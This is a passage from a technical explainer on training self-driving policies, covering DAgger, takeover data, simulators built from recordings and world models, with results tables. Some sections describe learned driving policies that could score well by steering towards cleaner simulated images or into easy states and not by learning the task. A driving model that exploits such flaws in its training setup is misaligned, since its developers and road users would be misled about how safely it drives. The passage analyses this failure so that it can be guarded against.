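A wider range of disturbances covers more mistakes, but it requires more recording or computation and can fill the data with situations the policy will never encounter. The right range also changes during training, since a policy that has learned to correct one error may make others.

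DART sets the noise partly by measuring the policy's errors instead of guessing, but it measures them only in states that the expert reached, with or without noise. Mistakes that the policy makes only after drifting beyond those states don't affect the noise, and the next recordings won't show how to correct them.

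## On-policy data from real vehicles

Developers can let the policy drive and ask the expert for the correct action in each state it reaches, so they don't have to guess what mistakes it will make. The best-known way to do this is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011.

### The DAgger algorithm

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
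2. Let this policy drive and store the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the correct action for each of these states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on everything collected so far.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, then keep the policy that does best in a final check.

For the drifting car, the second round adds views from near the right-hand line, each paired with the expert's steering back to the left.

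The expert can also share the driving while the data is being collected. In round $i$, the car follows the mixed policy

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$$

At each decision, the expert $\pi^*$ acts with probability $\beta_i$, and the learned policy $\hat\pi_i$ acts otherwise. Usually $\beta_1=1$, so the expert does all the driving in the first round. In the simplest version, the learned policy does all the driving after that. Alternatively, $\beta_i$ can shrink by a constant factor each round, for example to 50% in the second and 25% in the third. Early policies make many mistakes that later ones won't, and mixing in the expert's actions keeps the car out of states that later policies won't reach. But the average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds must approach zero, or too much of the data will come from the expert's driving.

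Ross and colleagues compared these settings in the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. On stages about 4,250 long, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 when the expert's share halved each round, against 2,980 with the simplest version. The researchers suggest that early policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, which filled the simplest version's data with examples from one spot. Learning was much slower when the expert's share shrank by only a tenth each round.

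DAgger keeps the data from every round because each new policy reaches different states from the one before. A policy trained only on the latest runs could lose an earlier correction and repeat the mistake. SEARN, an older method, was unstable in the Mario game when a policy trained on the latest runs completely replaced its predecessor.

### What the guarantee requires

For behavioural cloning, the extra cost can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

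$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+c$$

Here $u$ is again the most that one wrong decision can cost if the expert then takes over, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The error $\varepsilon_N$ is

$$\varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\bigl[\ell(s,\pi)\bigr]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training can choose from, $d_{\pi_i}$ is the state distribution in round $i$, and $\ell$ is a loss at least as large as the probability of disagreeing with the expert. In words, $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states pooled from all $N$ rounds.

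The proof uses a result from online learning, in which a program has to choose a policy before it receives each new batch of data. If it always chooses the policy that does best on all earlier batches, its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, each batch comes from the states the current policy reached, apart from the expert's share of the driving. So if the average loss is low, at least one policy must have a low error on its own states, and the bound with $u$ applies to it.

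The guarantee is only useful if some policy in the class makes few errors on the pooled data. If the network is too small, or its camera doesn't capture something the expert relies on, even the best policy might get 1% of the decisions wrong. With $u=20$ and $T=600$, the limit on the extra cost is then 120 plus the constant, instead of the 1.2 calculated earlier for an error rate of 0.0001.

Two other conditions are hard to meet with a modern driving network. The loss must be strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is true of simple linear controllers but not of neural networks. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. Ignoring constants, that means 12,000 rounds in this example, while the experiments below used 3 to 20.

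### A kart that stopped falling off

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. When it did, the game put it back in the middle of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed. A linear controller received an image of 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering five times a second. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Each round of DAgger added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

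The controller trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more data. Most of those laps were very similar and included few examples of recovering from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that switches at random between the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

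### Why this is awkward with cars

A simulated kart can fall off its track without harming anyone. In a real car, the first policies have to be allowed to make mistakes while a safety driver stands ready to prevent accidents. If the driver steps in too early, the car never reaches the states from which the method needs data.

Labelling is also hard for a person. Suppose the policy is steering and the driver's wheel only records the driver's corrections. The car needs 2 degrees to the left, so the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees. When the car doesn't respond, the driver turns it to 4 degrees, then 8, and the log records a correction four times too strong. Pan, Cheng and colleagues make this objection in *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2017). People need to feel the car respond to choose good actions, so their labels for states that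 another driver reached are often biased and inconsistent. Labelling stored frames afterwards is no better, because a single image doesn't show how the car was moving.

A fleet also produces too many frames for people to label them all. A thousand cars that each drive for one hour a day, recorded at ten frames a second, produce 36 million frames. At two seconds per label, a day's driving would take 20,000 hours to label, or a working day for 2,500 people. Most of these labels would add little, because a policy that drives reasonably well seldom needs correcting. The DAVE team had the same problem in 2004, when most of the frames a person had labelled trained the robot to go straight.

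### A planning program as the expert

A program used as the expert can label every frame without the physical feedback a human driver relies on. Pan and colleagues tried this with AutoRally, a 22 kg car one metre long, on an oval dirt track about 30 m long and 3 m wide. The expert was a planning program that repeatedly computed the best controls for the next two seconds and carried out only the first step. It needed precise satellite positioning and motion sensors that together cost more than \$6,000. The network that learned from it used one camera and wheel-speed sensors costing less than \$500, and controlled both steering and throttle.

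The researchers compared ordinary behavioural cloning, which they call batch learning, with DAgger. They gave both methods the same amount of data and tested each policy in three one-minute runs at a target speed of 7.5 m/s. Each policy made 50 decisions a second, or 3,000 in a full run.

| Training | Examples | Average speed | Share of the run completed | Average difference from the expert's actions |
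|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 100% | 0.108 |
| Cloning | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 51% | 0.108 |
| Cloning | 9,000 | 5.79 m/s | 53% | 0.123 |
| Cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 69% | 0.105 |
| DAgger, one round | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 0.090 |
| DAgger, two rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 m/s | 100% | 0.075 |
| DAgger, three rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 m/s | 100% | 0.064 |

The planning program averaged 6.05 m/s, so the DAgger policies roughly matched its speed without crashing. The last column gives the error on each policy's own runs. Quadrupling the amount of expert driving hardly changed this error, while three rounds of DAgger reduced it by 41%. The cloned policy trained on the least data, which was the starting point for DAgger, also finished every run, but it drove a metre per second slower, which gave it more time to correct its steering.

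The evidence is strong for a real-vehicle experiment but limited in scope. All the driving took place on one small track with no traffic, and each row of results is based on only three test runs. An operator stopped the car by remote control when it was about to crash, and the researchers left those runs out of the training data, so the data lacked the most dangerous states.

The expert also did much of the driving while the researchers collected data. Its share was 60% in the first round, 36% in the second and about 21% in the third. Because the computer chose between the expert and the policy 50 times a second, the policy rarely had control for long. The chance that it made ten decisions in a row, or a fifth of a second of driving, was about one in 10,000 in the first round and still only about 9% in the third. Ross and colleagues' theory limits how far the states from mixed driving can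 differ from the policy's own, but the limit is informative only when the expert's share, $\beta$, is below $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of decisions per run. With 3,000 decisions per run, this schedule would take 16 rounds to reach that point, so the theory doesn't explain why three were enough.

An earlier paper on the same car, *Deep AutoRally*, recommends DAgger when a planning program can act as the expert and the goal is easy to express as a cost function. The researchers could not easily write a cost function for avoiding obstacles that worked from camera images, so they used ordinary cloning of a human driver, and the car avoided obstacles at 4 to 5 m/s. To use DAgger this way on public roads, engineers would need a planning program that handles traffic reliably enough to imitate, which is much harder to build than one for an empty oval track.

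### Letting the expert take over

SafeDAgger, which Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed in 2016, is one of two variants of DAgger that pass control to the expert when the policy is about to fail. A second network predicts whether the policy's action will differ much from the expert's. When it predicts a large difference, the expert drives, and only those states go into the new training data. This reduces the number of crashes and labels. Zhang and Cho tested the method only in simulation, as Pan and colleagues point out.

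In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, a safety driver watches the policy, takes control when they judge the situation unsafe, and gives it back once the car is safe again. The training data includes the driver's actions only from when they were in control, so they felt the car respond to every correction.

When a person takes over from the policy, their driving provides labels from that point on, but not for the seconds before the takeover, when the policy made its mistake. The person also decides which mistakes enter the data by choosing when to take over.

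### Learning from the seconds after a takeover

Cars with a safety driver or a driver-assistance system produce this kind of data without special recording sessions. According to *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), developers systematically record takeovers, but academic research has hardly explored their use because no open data exists. That study and two from 2026 simulate takeovers in CARLA instead. All three have co-authors from carmakers or their software companies (Changan for *TakeAD*, and Xiaomi and Volkswagen's CARIAD for the later two). PDM-Lite, a planning program with exact information about the simulated world, replaces the human driver. These studies can therefore show what a policy might learn from a consistent expert, but they contain no human takeovers.

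In the TakeAD experiments, the expert program took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues collected about 5,800 to 8,600 examples per round and combined them with all the earlier data, as in DAgger. They then added a second stage, called preference optimization, that uses the action the policy would have taken, which DAgger discards. This stage trains the policy to raise the probability of the expert's action relative to that of the policy's first choice.

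On the Bench2Drive routes, one round of the DAgger stage alone raised the success rate from 25.4% to 29.8%. The preference stage alone raised it to 33.2%, and both together to 34.9%. After four rounds the success rate reached 40.8%, and then the gains levelled off. Over the same training, the policy's average open-loop error rose from 0.87 to 0.91 m, so testing only on recordings would have made the new policy look worse than the old one.

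Takeovers helped less with the inertia problem. The TakeAD policy still needed a fixed rule that pressed the accelerator after the car had stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included takeovers in which the expert got a stuck car moving again. Its full method reduced the share of routes that timed out from 12.4% to 9.2% without a similar rule.

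### Learning from the seconds before

A policy trained only on what the human driver does after a takeover learns to recover from mistakes but not necessarily to avoid them. The log doesn't show the right actions for the moments before the takeover, only the policy's own. Those actions led to the takeover, so treating them as the expert's would train the policy to repeat its mistake.

Gao and colleagues filled this gap with written warnings. Their method, TakeVLA, starts from SimLingo, a camera-based policy that outputs a path and a short sentence about what to do. For the second before each takeover, they trained it to output a warning that matched the cause, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. They set no target path for that second, relying on the link the network had already learned between words and actions.

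Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, object that the same warning can call for very different steering and braking in different states. They wanted an exact path for each moment, but found that they couldn't always rely on the expert, PDM-Lite, to provide one. They ran PDM-Lite in states from just before simulated collisions and calculated where its plans would lead. A collision was predicted for 43.2% of the plans from the last second before impact, 29.6% of those from the last two seconds, and only 0.47% of those from after the takeover. If the two-second window includes all the frames from the last second, only about 11% of the plans from the earlier second would have failed. An expert's action is therefore not always a correct label in a state that the expert would never have got into.

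PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and responds to danger mainly by braking, which may come too late. Zhong and colleagues gave it more options:

1. If full braking would avoid the predicted collision, keep that plan.
2. Otherwise, shift the path sideways in steps of 0.2 m, up to 3 m, away from the other road user's direction of motion.
3. At junctions, also try slowing to a half or a quarter of the current speed, because stopping there could leave the car in the way.
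4. Calculate the outcome of each combination and keep one that stays in the lane and hits nothing.

The same calculation determined the timing of some takeovers. The policy kept control as long as braking alone could still prevent the collision. The expert usually took over when the collision was about a second away and only a new path could prevent it. This let the policy get into serious danger while recovery was still possible.

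The two 2026 studies measured the benefit of including data from the moments before a takeover. Both started from versions of SimLingo and tested on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The table gives the success rate, with the driving score in brackets.

| Study | Before the extra training | With data from after takeovers | With data from before takeovers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, first round | 64.8% (84.8) | 68.0% (86.7) | 68.4% (87.3) |
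| Zhong and colleagues | 66.4% (86.6) | 68.0% (88.1) | 73.5% (90.3) |

The warnings hardly changed the success rate in the first study, but they raised the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds. In the second study, the success rate rose by 5.5 percentage points, or about 12 routes, with exact paths. Since the studies used different triggers and amounts of data, the difference between their results doesn't prove that paths are more useful for training than words. Zhong and colleagues also report a total gain of 5.3 points in driving score over the original SimLingo's published score, but the gain over the version they started from is 3.8 points.

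Researchers have also not settled how much takeover data to use. Gao and colleagues got the best results when a fifth of the training examples came from around takeovers, and the worst when all of them did, which supports DAgger's rule of keeping the old data. Zhong and colleagues used three takeover examples for every ordinary one.

### What human takeovers would leave out

Real drivers don't calculate when to take over. One who reacts late gives the policy a good example of an emergency manoeuvre but no example of the gentle correction that would have been enough two seconds earlier. Timing seemed to matter in the simulations, where the success rate fell from 73.5% to 69.9% when Zhong and colleagues removed the takeovers timed by calculation.

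Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. They may dislike how closely the car follows a lorry, or want to take an exit that the system has no information about. Training on these takeovers as corrections would teach the policy that acceptable driving was a mistake. Zhong and colleagues drop examples in which the policy and the expert barely disagree on speed or steering. A filter like that would remove some needless takeovers, but not those in which the driver preferred a different speed.

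Many mistakes don't lead to a takeover. A driver will probably tolerate a car that sits 30 cm off centre or brakes a little late, so takeover data contains few examples of the small errors that grow into larger ones.

A driver may also take over because of something outside the policy's view, such as a motorcycle in the mirror. To avoid this, Zhong and colleagues limited the expert to road users visible to the policy's camera. They also discarded frames from before a collision if the other vehicle was not yet in view. The restricted expert drove worse than PDM-Lite, completing 81.8% of the Bench2Drive routes against 92.3%. However, the policy trained with the full method reached a success rate of 73.5%, compared with 66.7% for one trained with PDM-Lite and ordinary triggers. The two methods also differed in when the expert took over, so the restricted view may not explain the whole gap.

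Nearly half of Zhong and colleagues' new training examples came from expert takeovers that began only after the policy had crashed. Developers could not collect such data on public roads.

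## Simulators that rebuild recorded drives

A simulator built from a recorded drive lets the policy drive on a copy of a real road. The policy's steering moves the simulated car, and a program computes what the camera would have recorded from each new position, as in NVIDIA's 2016 video simulator. The policy's errors take the car into states that are missing from the log, without putting anyone at risk.

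NVIDIA used its simulator for testing, not for training. In April 2025, Goff and colleagues at comma.ai published a comparison of policies trained in two simulators of this kind. Both simulators had to provide images from positions the recorded car never reached, and each image needed a correct action to go with it.

### Moving the camera with a depth map

One of comma.ai's simulators uses reprojection, which computes from a recorded image what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. NVIDIA's 2016 program did this by assuming that the ground was flat. comma.ai's simulator uses a depth map, which contains an estimated distance for every pixel. The basic procedure is as follows:

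1. From a pixel's position and depth, calculate where the point it shows lies in space.
2. Calculate where that point lies relative to the displaced camera.
3. Project the point onto the new image and copy the pixel's colour there.
4. Fill in the areas that no recorded pixel covers.

For a pixel $u$ with depth $Z$, the new position $u'$ is given by

$$u'\propto K\,(R\,Z\,K^{-1}u+t)$$

where $K$ describes the lens, and $R$ and $t$ describe the camera's rotation and shift. Both positions have a 1 added as a third coordinate, and the result has to be divided by its own third coordinate.

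Suppose the camera has a focal length of 900 pixels and moves 1 m to the right. In the image, a kerb 10 m ahead shifts 90 pixels to the left, and a parked car 20 m ahead shifts 45 pixels. With a correct depth map, the back of the car shifts as a whole instead of leaning as it would under the flat-ground assumption. But if the depth map puts the car at 25 m, the car shifts only 36 pixels, an error of 9 pixels. For a camera shift of 4 m, the error is 36 pixels. Moving the camera farther also widens the gap in the image where the car had hidden the background. Goff and colleagues therefore kept the simulated camera close to the recorded one, typically within 4 m.

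This range is more than enough for steering within a lane but small for errors in speed. A policy that drives 1 m/s slower than the human did is 4 m behind after four seconds. The simulator could switch to an earlier frame, but then the other vehicles would be in their earlier positions too.

### Generating the next image

comma.ai's other simulator is a world model, a learned model that predicts the next sensor images from past images and the car's motion. At each step, the policy receives the latest image and chooses an action, a model of the car calculates the resulting motion, and the world model generates the next image to match. In symbols, it draws the next image $o_{t+1}$ from

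$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},\,m_t,\,f)$$

where $o_{\le t}$ stands for the images so far, $m_t$ for the car's motion, and $f$ for information from later in the recorded drive.

A world model doesn't need a depth map because it has learned from many recordings how scenes change as a car moves. It can also generate plausible content for areas hidden from the recording camera. However, no geometric formula ensures that moving the car 1 m shifts the kerb by the right amount, so the accuracy of the shift depends on what the model learned.

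### A path back to the recorded drive

The future information $f$ helps solve the labelling problem. A person can't label every image from a simulator, and a planning program would need exact positions for everything in the scene. Instead, comma.ai used a model that takes the recorded future as input and outputs a path leading to it.

Ordinary recordings are enough to train such a model. For any two moments a few seconds apart, the log contains the path the driver took between them, so the model can learn to reproduce that path from the camera images at both moments. Lane changes are useful here because they show how drivers move sideways. They mislead a network that receives only the present view, but this model also receives the later images, which show where the driver was going.

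A policy might let the simulated car drift 0.8 m to the right of the lane's center, while the recording shows the car in the middle of the lane three seconds later. The model receives the view from the off-center position together with the recorded future, and the paths that fit both move the car 0.8 m back to the left. If the car is parallel to the lane at both ends, a smooth path needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s². By the same calculation, a 3.5 m lane change over five seconds takes about 0.8 m/s², so the recovery is well within what drivers do in the recordings.

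The policy learns from these paths in a repeated cycle:

1. The policy drives in the simulator from some point in a recording.
2. In each state it reaches, the model with access to the future outputs a path back to the recorded drive.
3. Training adjusts the policy so that its own output comes closer to this path.
4. The updated policy drives again and reaches different states.

The policy never receives information about the future, because it won't have any on the road. It has to learn from camera images alone what the better-informed model inferred from the start and end of the path. As in DAgger, an expert labels the states that the policy reached by its own actions, but here the expert is a learned model. ALVINN's steering formula also aimed the van at a point the human driver would have reached.

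This method carries over some of the driver's habits. If the human kept 0.3 m to the left of the lane centre, the path does too. At a fork, the path follows the road the human took, so the policy also needs a route command.

### comma.ai's comparison

Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recordings with policies trained in the two simulators. They tested each policy in closed loop to see whether it would settle into a good position in its lane and whether it would complete a lane change.

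| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojection simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy trained in the world model passed every lane-centring test, while another policy failed 19, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Yet the policy that passed every test had a 9% higher error on recordings than the other.

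The results don't show which simulator is better for training, because the scores of the policies trained in them differ by a single lane-change test. A perfect score on only 24 tests also doesn't rule out failures, since a policy that fails one time in ten would still pass all 24 about 8% of the time.

The test simulator was separate from the two used for training, so the policies could not succeed by relying on clues specific to their training images. Chen and colleagues' comparison of networks trained with and without altered images did not use a separate test simulator. Even with a separate simulator, training on imperfect images may have made the two successful policies less sensitive to artificial-looking scenes in general, which could account for part of their advantage.

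The experiment tested only steering, so it provides no evidence about braking for a pedestrian or keeping a safe distance from a lorry. The test simulator was simple, and comma.ai evaluated its own policies.

Goff and colleagues also put policies trained this way into comma.ai's driver-assistance system, where 500 drivers used them on real roads. This is evidence that training in a simulator can produce a policy that people are willing to use. But the measure was the share of time the system was engaged. As with DAVE-2's 98%, this share can be high even when drivers make frequent corrections, so it doesn't show that the policy drove safely. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and probably do so more on easy roads. They watch the road and prevent many of the crashes that would otherwise reveal a dangerous policy.

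### Image faults that reveal the car's position

Reprojection assumes a static scene, so other vehicles don't react to the policy's car, just as in a replayed log. When the simulated car turns at night, its headlights should light a different patch of road, but reprojection leaves the lit patch where it was in the recording. Reflections on a wet surface also change with the viewpoint in ways that a depth map doesn't capture.

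These faults, like errors in the depth map, tend to get worse as the simulated camera moves away from the recorded one. They can therefore reveal how far the car is from the recorded path, which the policy is trained to steer towards. A policy can do well in such a simulator by steering towards cleaner images and ignoring the lane lines, much as ALVINN steered by smears in its shifted images. Images from the road don't contain these faults, so the policy can't steer by them there.

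To make this harder, Goff and colleagues limited the policy's image features to about 700 bits of information. These features are the numbers that the image-processing part of the network passes to the part that decides how to drive. For comparison, a grey image of 512 by 256 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, is about a million bits.

Adding random noise to features is a standard way to impose such a limit. If a feature has variance $S$ and the noise has variance $N$, the feature can carry at most

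$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)\text{ bits}$$

With $S/N=6$, each feature can carry 1.4 bits, so 500 features could carry about 700 bits in total. This leaves little room for fine image detail, so the network has to keep what is most useful for its task.

The limit alone can't rule out that the policies were steering by the simulator's faults. Offsets of up to 4 m on either side, in steps of 10 cm, give 80 possible values, which take only 6.3 bits to distinguish. A network could fit this into 700 bits if training rewarded it enough. Success in a different simulator and on real roads is therefore better evidence than the limit that the policies were not steering by these faults.

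### When the simulator has never met a swerve

A world model trained only on careful driving has few examples of a car heading off the road. When the policy steers that way, the model may still show the car staying on the road, so the policy gets no sign of its mistake. Even if the model partly follows the steering, showing a shift of 0.3 m when the policy has moved the car 1 m to the right, the path back from 1 m away will not match the image.

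Goff and colleagues tested their world model with forced deviations of half a metre. This distance is sensible for lane keeping but not very unusual, since drivers are at least that far out about 1.2% of the time by the earlier normal-curve estimate. The test therefore provides little evidence about larger or more violent departures.

Yang and colleagues found that Vista, an earlier world model, did not follow a steering action that should have taken the car off the road. The CARLA clips in ReSim's training data were meant to prevent such failures. About half of these clips show hazardous driving. In those, PDM-Lite drove normally for one second, and then another program took over for four seconds and turned the car to one side, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the vehicle ahead.

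The researchers always gave the model the car's path for the CARLA clips, but withheld it for half of the real clips with known paths. The earlier frames of a hazardous clip don't show why the car suddenly leaves the road, so without the path, the model might have learned to expect crashes in normal driving.

The table shows the mismatch between the intended path and the path recovered from the generated video, for the 540 Waymo samples mentioned earlier.

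| Video | Model not given the path | Model given the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim, trained without CARLA clips | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Real footage, for comparison | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Real footage itself has a mismatch of 0.58. When the model was given the path, the CARLA clips reduced the mismatch above that level from 0.60 to 0.28. They also improved the simulation of ordinary driving, although all the paths in this test came from human drivers.

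Bad actions have no real footage to compare with, so Yang and colleagues asked 15 people to choose between videos from the three models, 40 times each. ReSim got the most votes both for realism and for following the path. People can easily tell whether a car has left the road, but are unlikely to notice a 20 cm position error, which matters for lane keeping.

Another experiment used ReSim's videos to choose between two planners in 300 difficult scenes where one had failed and the other had succeeded. A separate network scored the videos. The chosen plans scored 74.1 out of 100, compared with 69.7 when ReSim had trained without the CARLA clips. Averaging the two plans scored 66.8, and a perfect choice would have scored 94.2. The examples of bad driving in the CARLA clips helped the system recognize bad plans, but it still made many wrong choices.

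ReSim is also too slow for large-scale training. Generating four seconds of video takes two minutes on one NVIDIA A100 processor, 30 times as long as the drive. In closed loop, the policy receives new images only after completing each four-second path. At 30 m/s, a path that bends along an arc of 5 km radius takes the car 1.44 m off its line before the policy can correct it. Yang and colleagues demonstrated closed-loop driving from two starting scenes but left policy training to future work. They also report failures, such as a car passing through a parapet and objects changing after being hidden from view.

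### Errors that build up in the world model

A world model can have its own covariate shift even if the policy drives well. It is trained to continue real video, but in a rollout it soon has to continue its own generated video. A slightly blurred lane line in one image becomes part of the input for the next, and the blur can grow.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a driving world model, describes a remedy similar to on-policy training. In this method, called Self Forcing, the model trains on sequences of its own output, guided by a separate teacher model. The researchers measured the quality of 20-second rollouts with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video, with lower values being better.

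| Teacher | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on short videos | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Further training with a teacher for longer videos | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The additional training reduced the decline, but the distance still nearly tripled by the last five seconds. A policy that trains on long rollouts therefore learns from worse images towards the end of each one. Restarting often from real frames avoids this but also leaves less time for the policy's small errors to grow.

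### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Simulators can also be built with 3D Gaussian splatting, which combines the images from a whole recording into one model of the scene. The model consists of a very large number of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. A program adjusts these properties until the blobs reproduce the recorded images, and can then render the scene from a new position.

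The colour of a pixel is a weighted sum over the blobs along its line of sight, ordered from near to far:

$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, the first contributes 60% of the colour and the second contributes half of the remaining 40%, or 20%.

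Because splatting uses many frames, it can show part of a wall that a parked van hid in one frame but not in another. Reprojection from a single image would have no data for that part and would have to fill it in. Splatting also keeps stationary objects in the same place across rendered images, which a world model has to learn to do. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses splatting to render off-course views in advance for testing, and SimScale uses it for the disturbed drives described earlier.

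Splatting can't recover parts of a scene that the recording didn't capture. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists the faults that appear when the simulated camera moves far from the recorded route: blur, missing areas, ghost images and shapes floating in the air. It warns that these can cause a distribution shift for the policy. Objects that change shape, such as walking pedestrians, are also hard to reconstruct.

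NVIDIA's researchers trained a version of OmniDreams to repair such images. A model of this type usually generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The repair version, trained on pairs of faulty and clean images, starts from the faulty rendering instead. This keeps the geometry of the reconstructed scene while filling in missing detail. The examples look much cleaner, but the filled-in areas show what is likely to have been there and may be inaccurate. NVIDIA's earlier networks had steered by pixel changes too subtle for people to notice, so the repaired images would need the same kind of test.

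### What the large developers report

Waymo (2026) describes its simulator in a company post, *The Waymo World Model*. The model is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and laser-scanner data. It can replay a recorded drive along a different route, for example to test whether Waymo's car could safely have kept going where it gave way. Waymo says that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original, and that its own model stays realistic. Waymo supports this with videos but gives no measurements. The post also describes turning ordinary dash-cam footage into a simulation with all of the Waymo car's sensors, which could let Waymo simulate roads its fleet has never driven on.

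*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a system from the British company Wayve that generates matching video for several cameras, in scenes from the UK, the US and Germany. Wayve intends it for both common and rare situations. Its successor, GAIA-3, can change the car's path in a real recording while keeping the rest of the scene consistent, according to the survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026). The trade publication EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data. Wayve built GAIA-3 for evaluation, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025).

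Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes the GAIA models as a way to produce near-collisions and sudden cut-ins that are too rare or dangerous to record. The ReSim results are a reason for caution, since a convincing video may still show the wrong outcome.

Tesla's approach is known mainly from reports of a talk that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its AI team, gave at a computer vision conference in October 2025. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving* (2025) describes neural-network simulation as central to the company's method. According to a summary posted by Sawyer Merritt, Tesla considers evaluation its hardest problem because its models may do well offline but fail on the road. The summary also mentions a fast Gaussian-splatting system for inspecting scenes and a separate learned simulator that generates video for eight cameras at once. These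 second-hand accounts don't establish how accurately the simulator responds to bad steering.

NVIDIA has published the most technical detail about its simulator, OmniDreams, which was trained on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. At each step, the model receives recent images, a text description of the conditions, and a simple drawing of the lane lines with boxes for the other road users. The drawing depends on the simulated car's position, so the policy's actions change the view. With one camera, the model produces 68 images a second on a single GB300 processor, more than twice the recordings' rate of 30 a second.

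The single-camera version generates eight images at a time, or about 0.27 seconds of driving. The simulator has to fix the paths of the car and other road users for that long, and the policy can't change course until the next batch. On the 5 km arc at 30 m/s, the car drifts less than 1 cm during a batch, compared with 1.44 m during one of ReSim's four-second steps. The four-camera version generates 16 images at a time, or about half a second of driving, and the car drifts about 3 cm. These delays are small for lane keeping, but half a second is a long time in an emergency.

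A simulator with realistic images can still have unrealistic traffic. In OmniDreams, a recording or a separate traffic model controls the boxes that represent vehicles, and the image generator draws vehicles to match. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that popular simulators still move other vehicles by simple rules or replay their recorded paths.

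kashyap7x writes in *World Modeling for Physical AI* that the systems from NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo all point towards using world models for closed-loop training. Their published demonstrations so far mostly generate scenes and test policies, whereas comma.ai's experiment measured what a policy learned from driving in the simulator.

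## Training on the policy's own simulated drives

A simulator produces the situations that the policy's own steering leads to, but it doesn't supply the right action in those situations. Researchers at comma.ai got these actions from a second model that had access to the recorded future. Other researchers compare the policy's plan directly with the recorded future, penalize bad outcomes such as collisions, or train without any human driving data.

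### The recorded future as the target

After a drift, the rest of the human's recorded path can itself serve as the target, without a second model to plan the way back. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, trained networks this way. Their networks receive a map and the recent positions of all road users, and output several possible paths for their own car. Training works as follows:

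1. The network plans several six-second paths from a recorded state.
2. A program picks the path closest to the human's, and the simulated car follows it for two seconds while the other road users move as they did in the recording.
3. The network plans again from wherever the car has ended up.
4. The loss compares the new plan with the rest of the human's path.
5. The car drives for two more seconds, and the last two steps repeat.

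The researchers don't let the loss from a later plan change the earlier one. To see what this rules out, let $x_0$ be the car's sideways offset from the human's path and $a_\theta(x_0)$ the sideways movement that the network plans. The next offset is $x_1=x_0+a_\theta(x_0)$. From there the right movement is $-x_1$, so the error is $e=a_\theta(x_1)+x_1$. The gradient of $e^2$, which tells training how to adjust the parameters $\theta$, is

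$$2e\left[\frac{\partial a_\theta(x_1)}{\partial\theta}+\bigl(1+a_\theta'(x_1)\bigr)\frac{\partial a_\theta(x_0)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

The first term changes what the network does at $x_1$. The second changes the earlier plan, so the car reaches a different state. Yadav and colleagues drop the second term because they suspect it lets the network lower its loss by steering into states where planning is easy, instead of learning to recover from the states it reaches.

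The evidence for this is indirect. Networks trained with both terms had their lowest collision rate when they replanned as often as in training. Networks trained without the second term also performed adequately when they replanned more often.

The table shows the results when the networks made a new plan every half-second.

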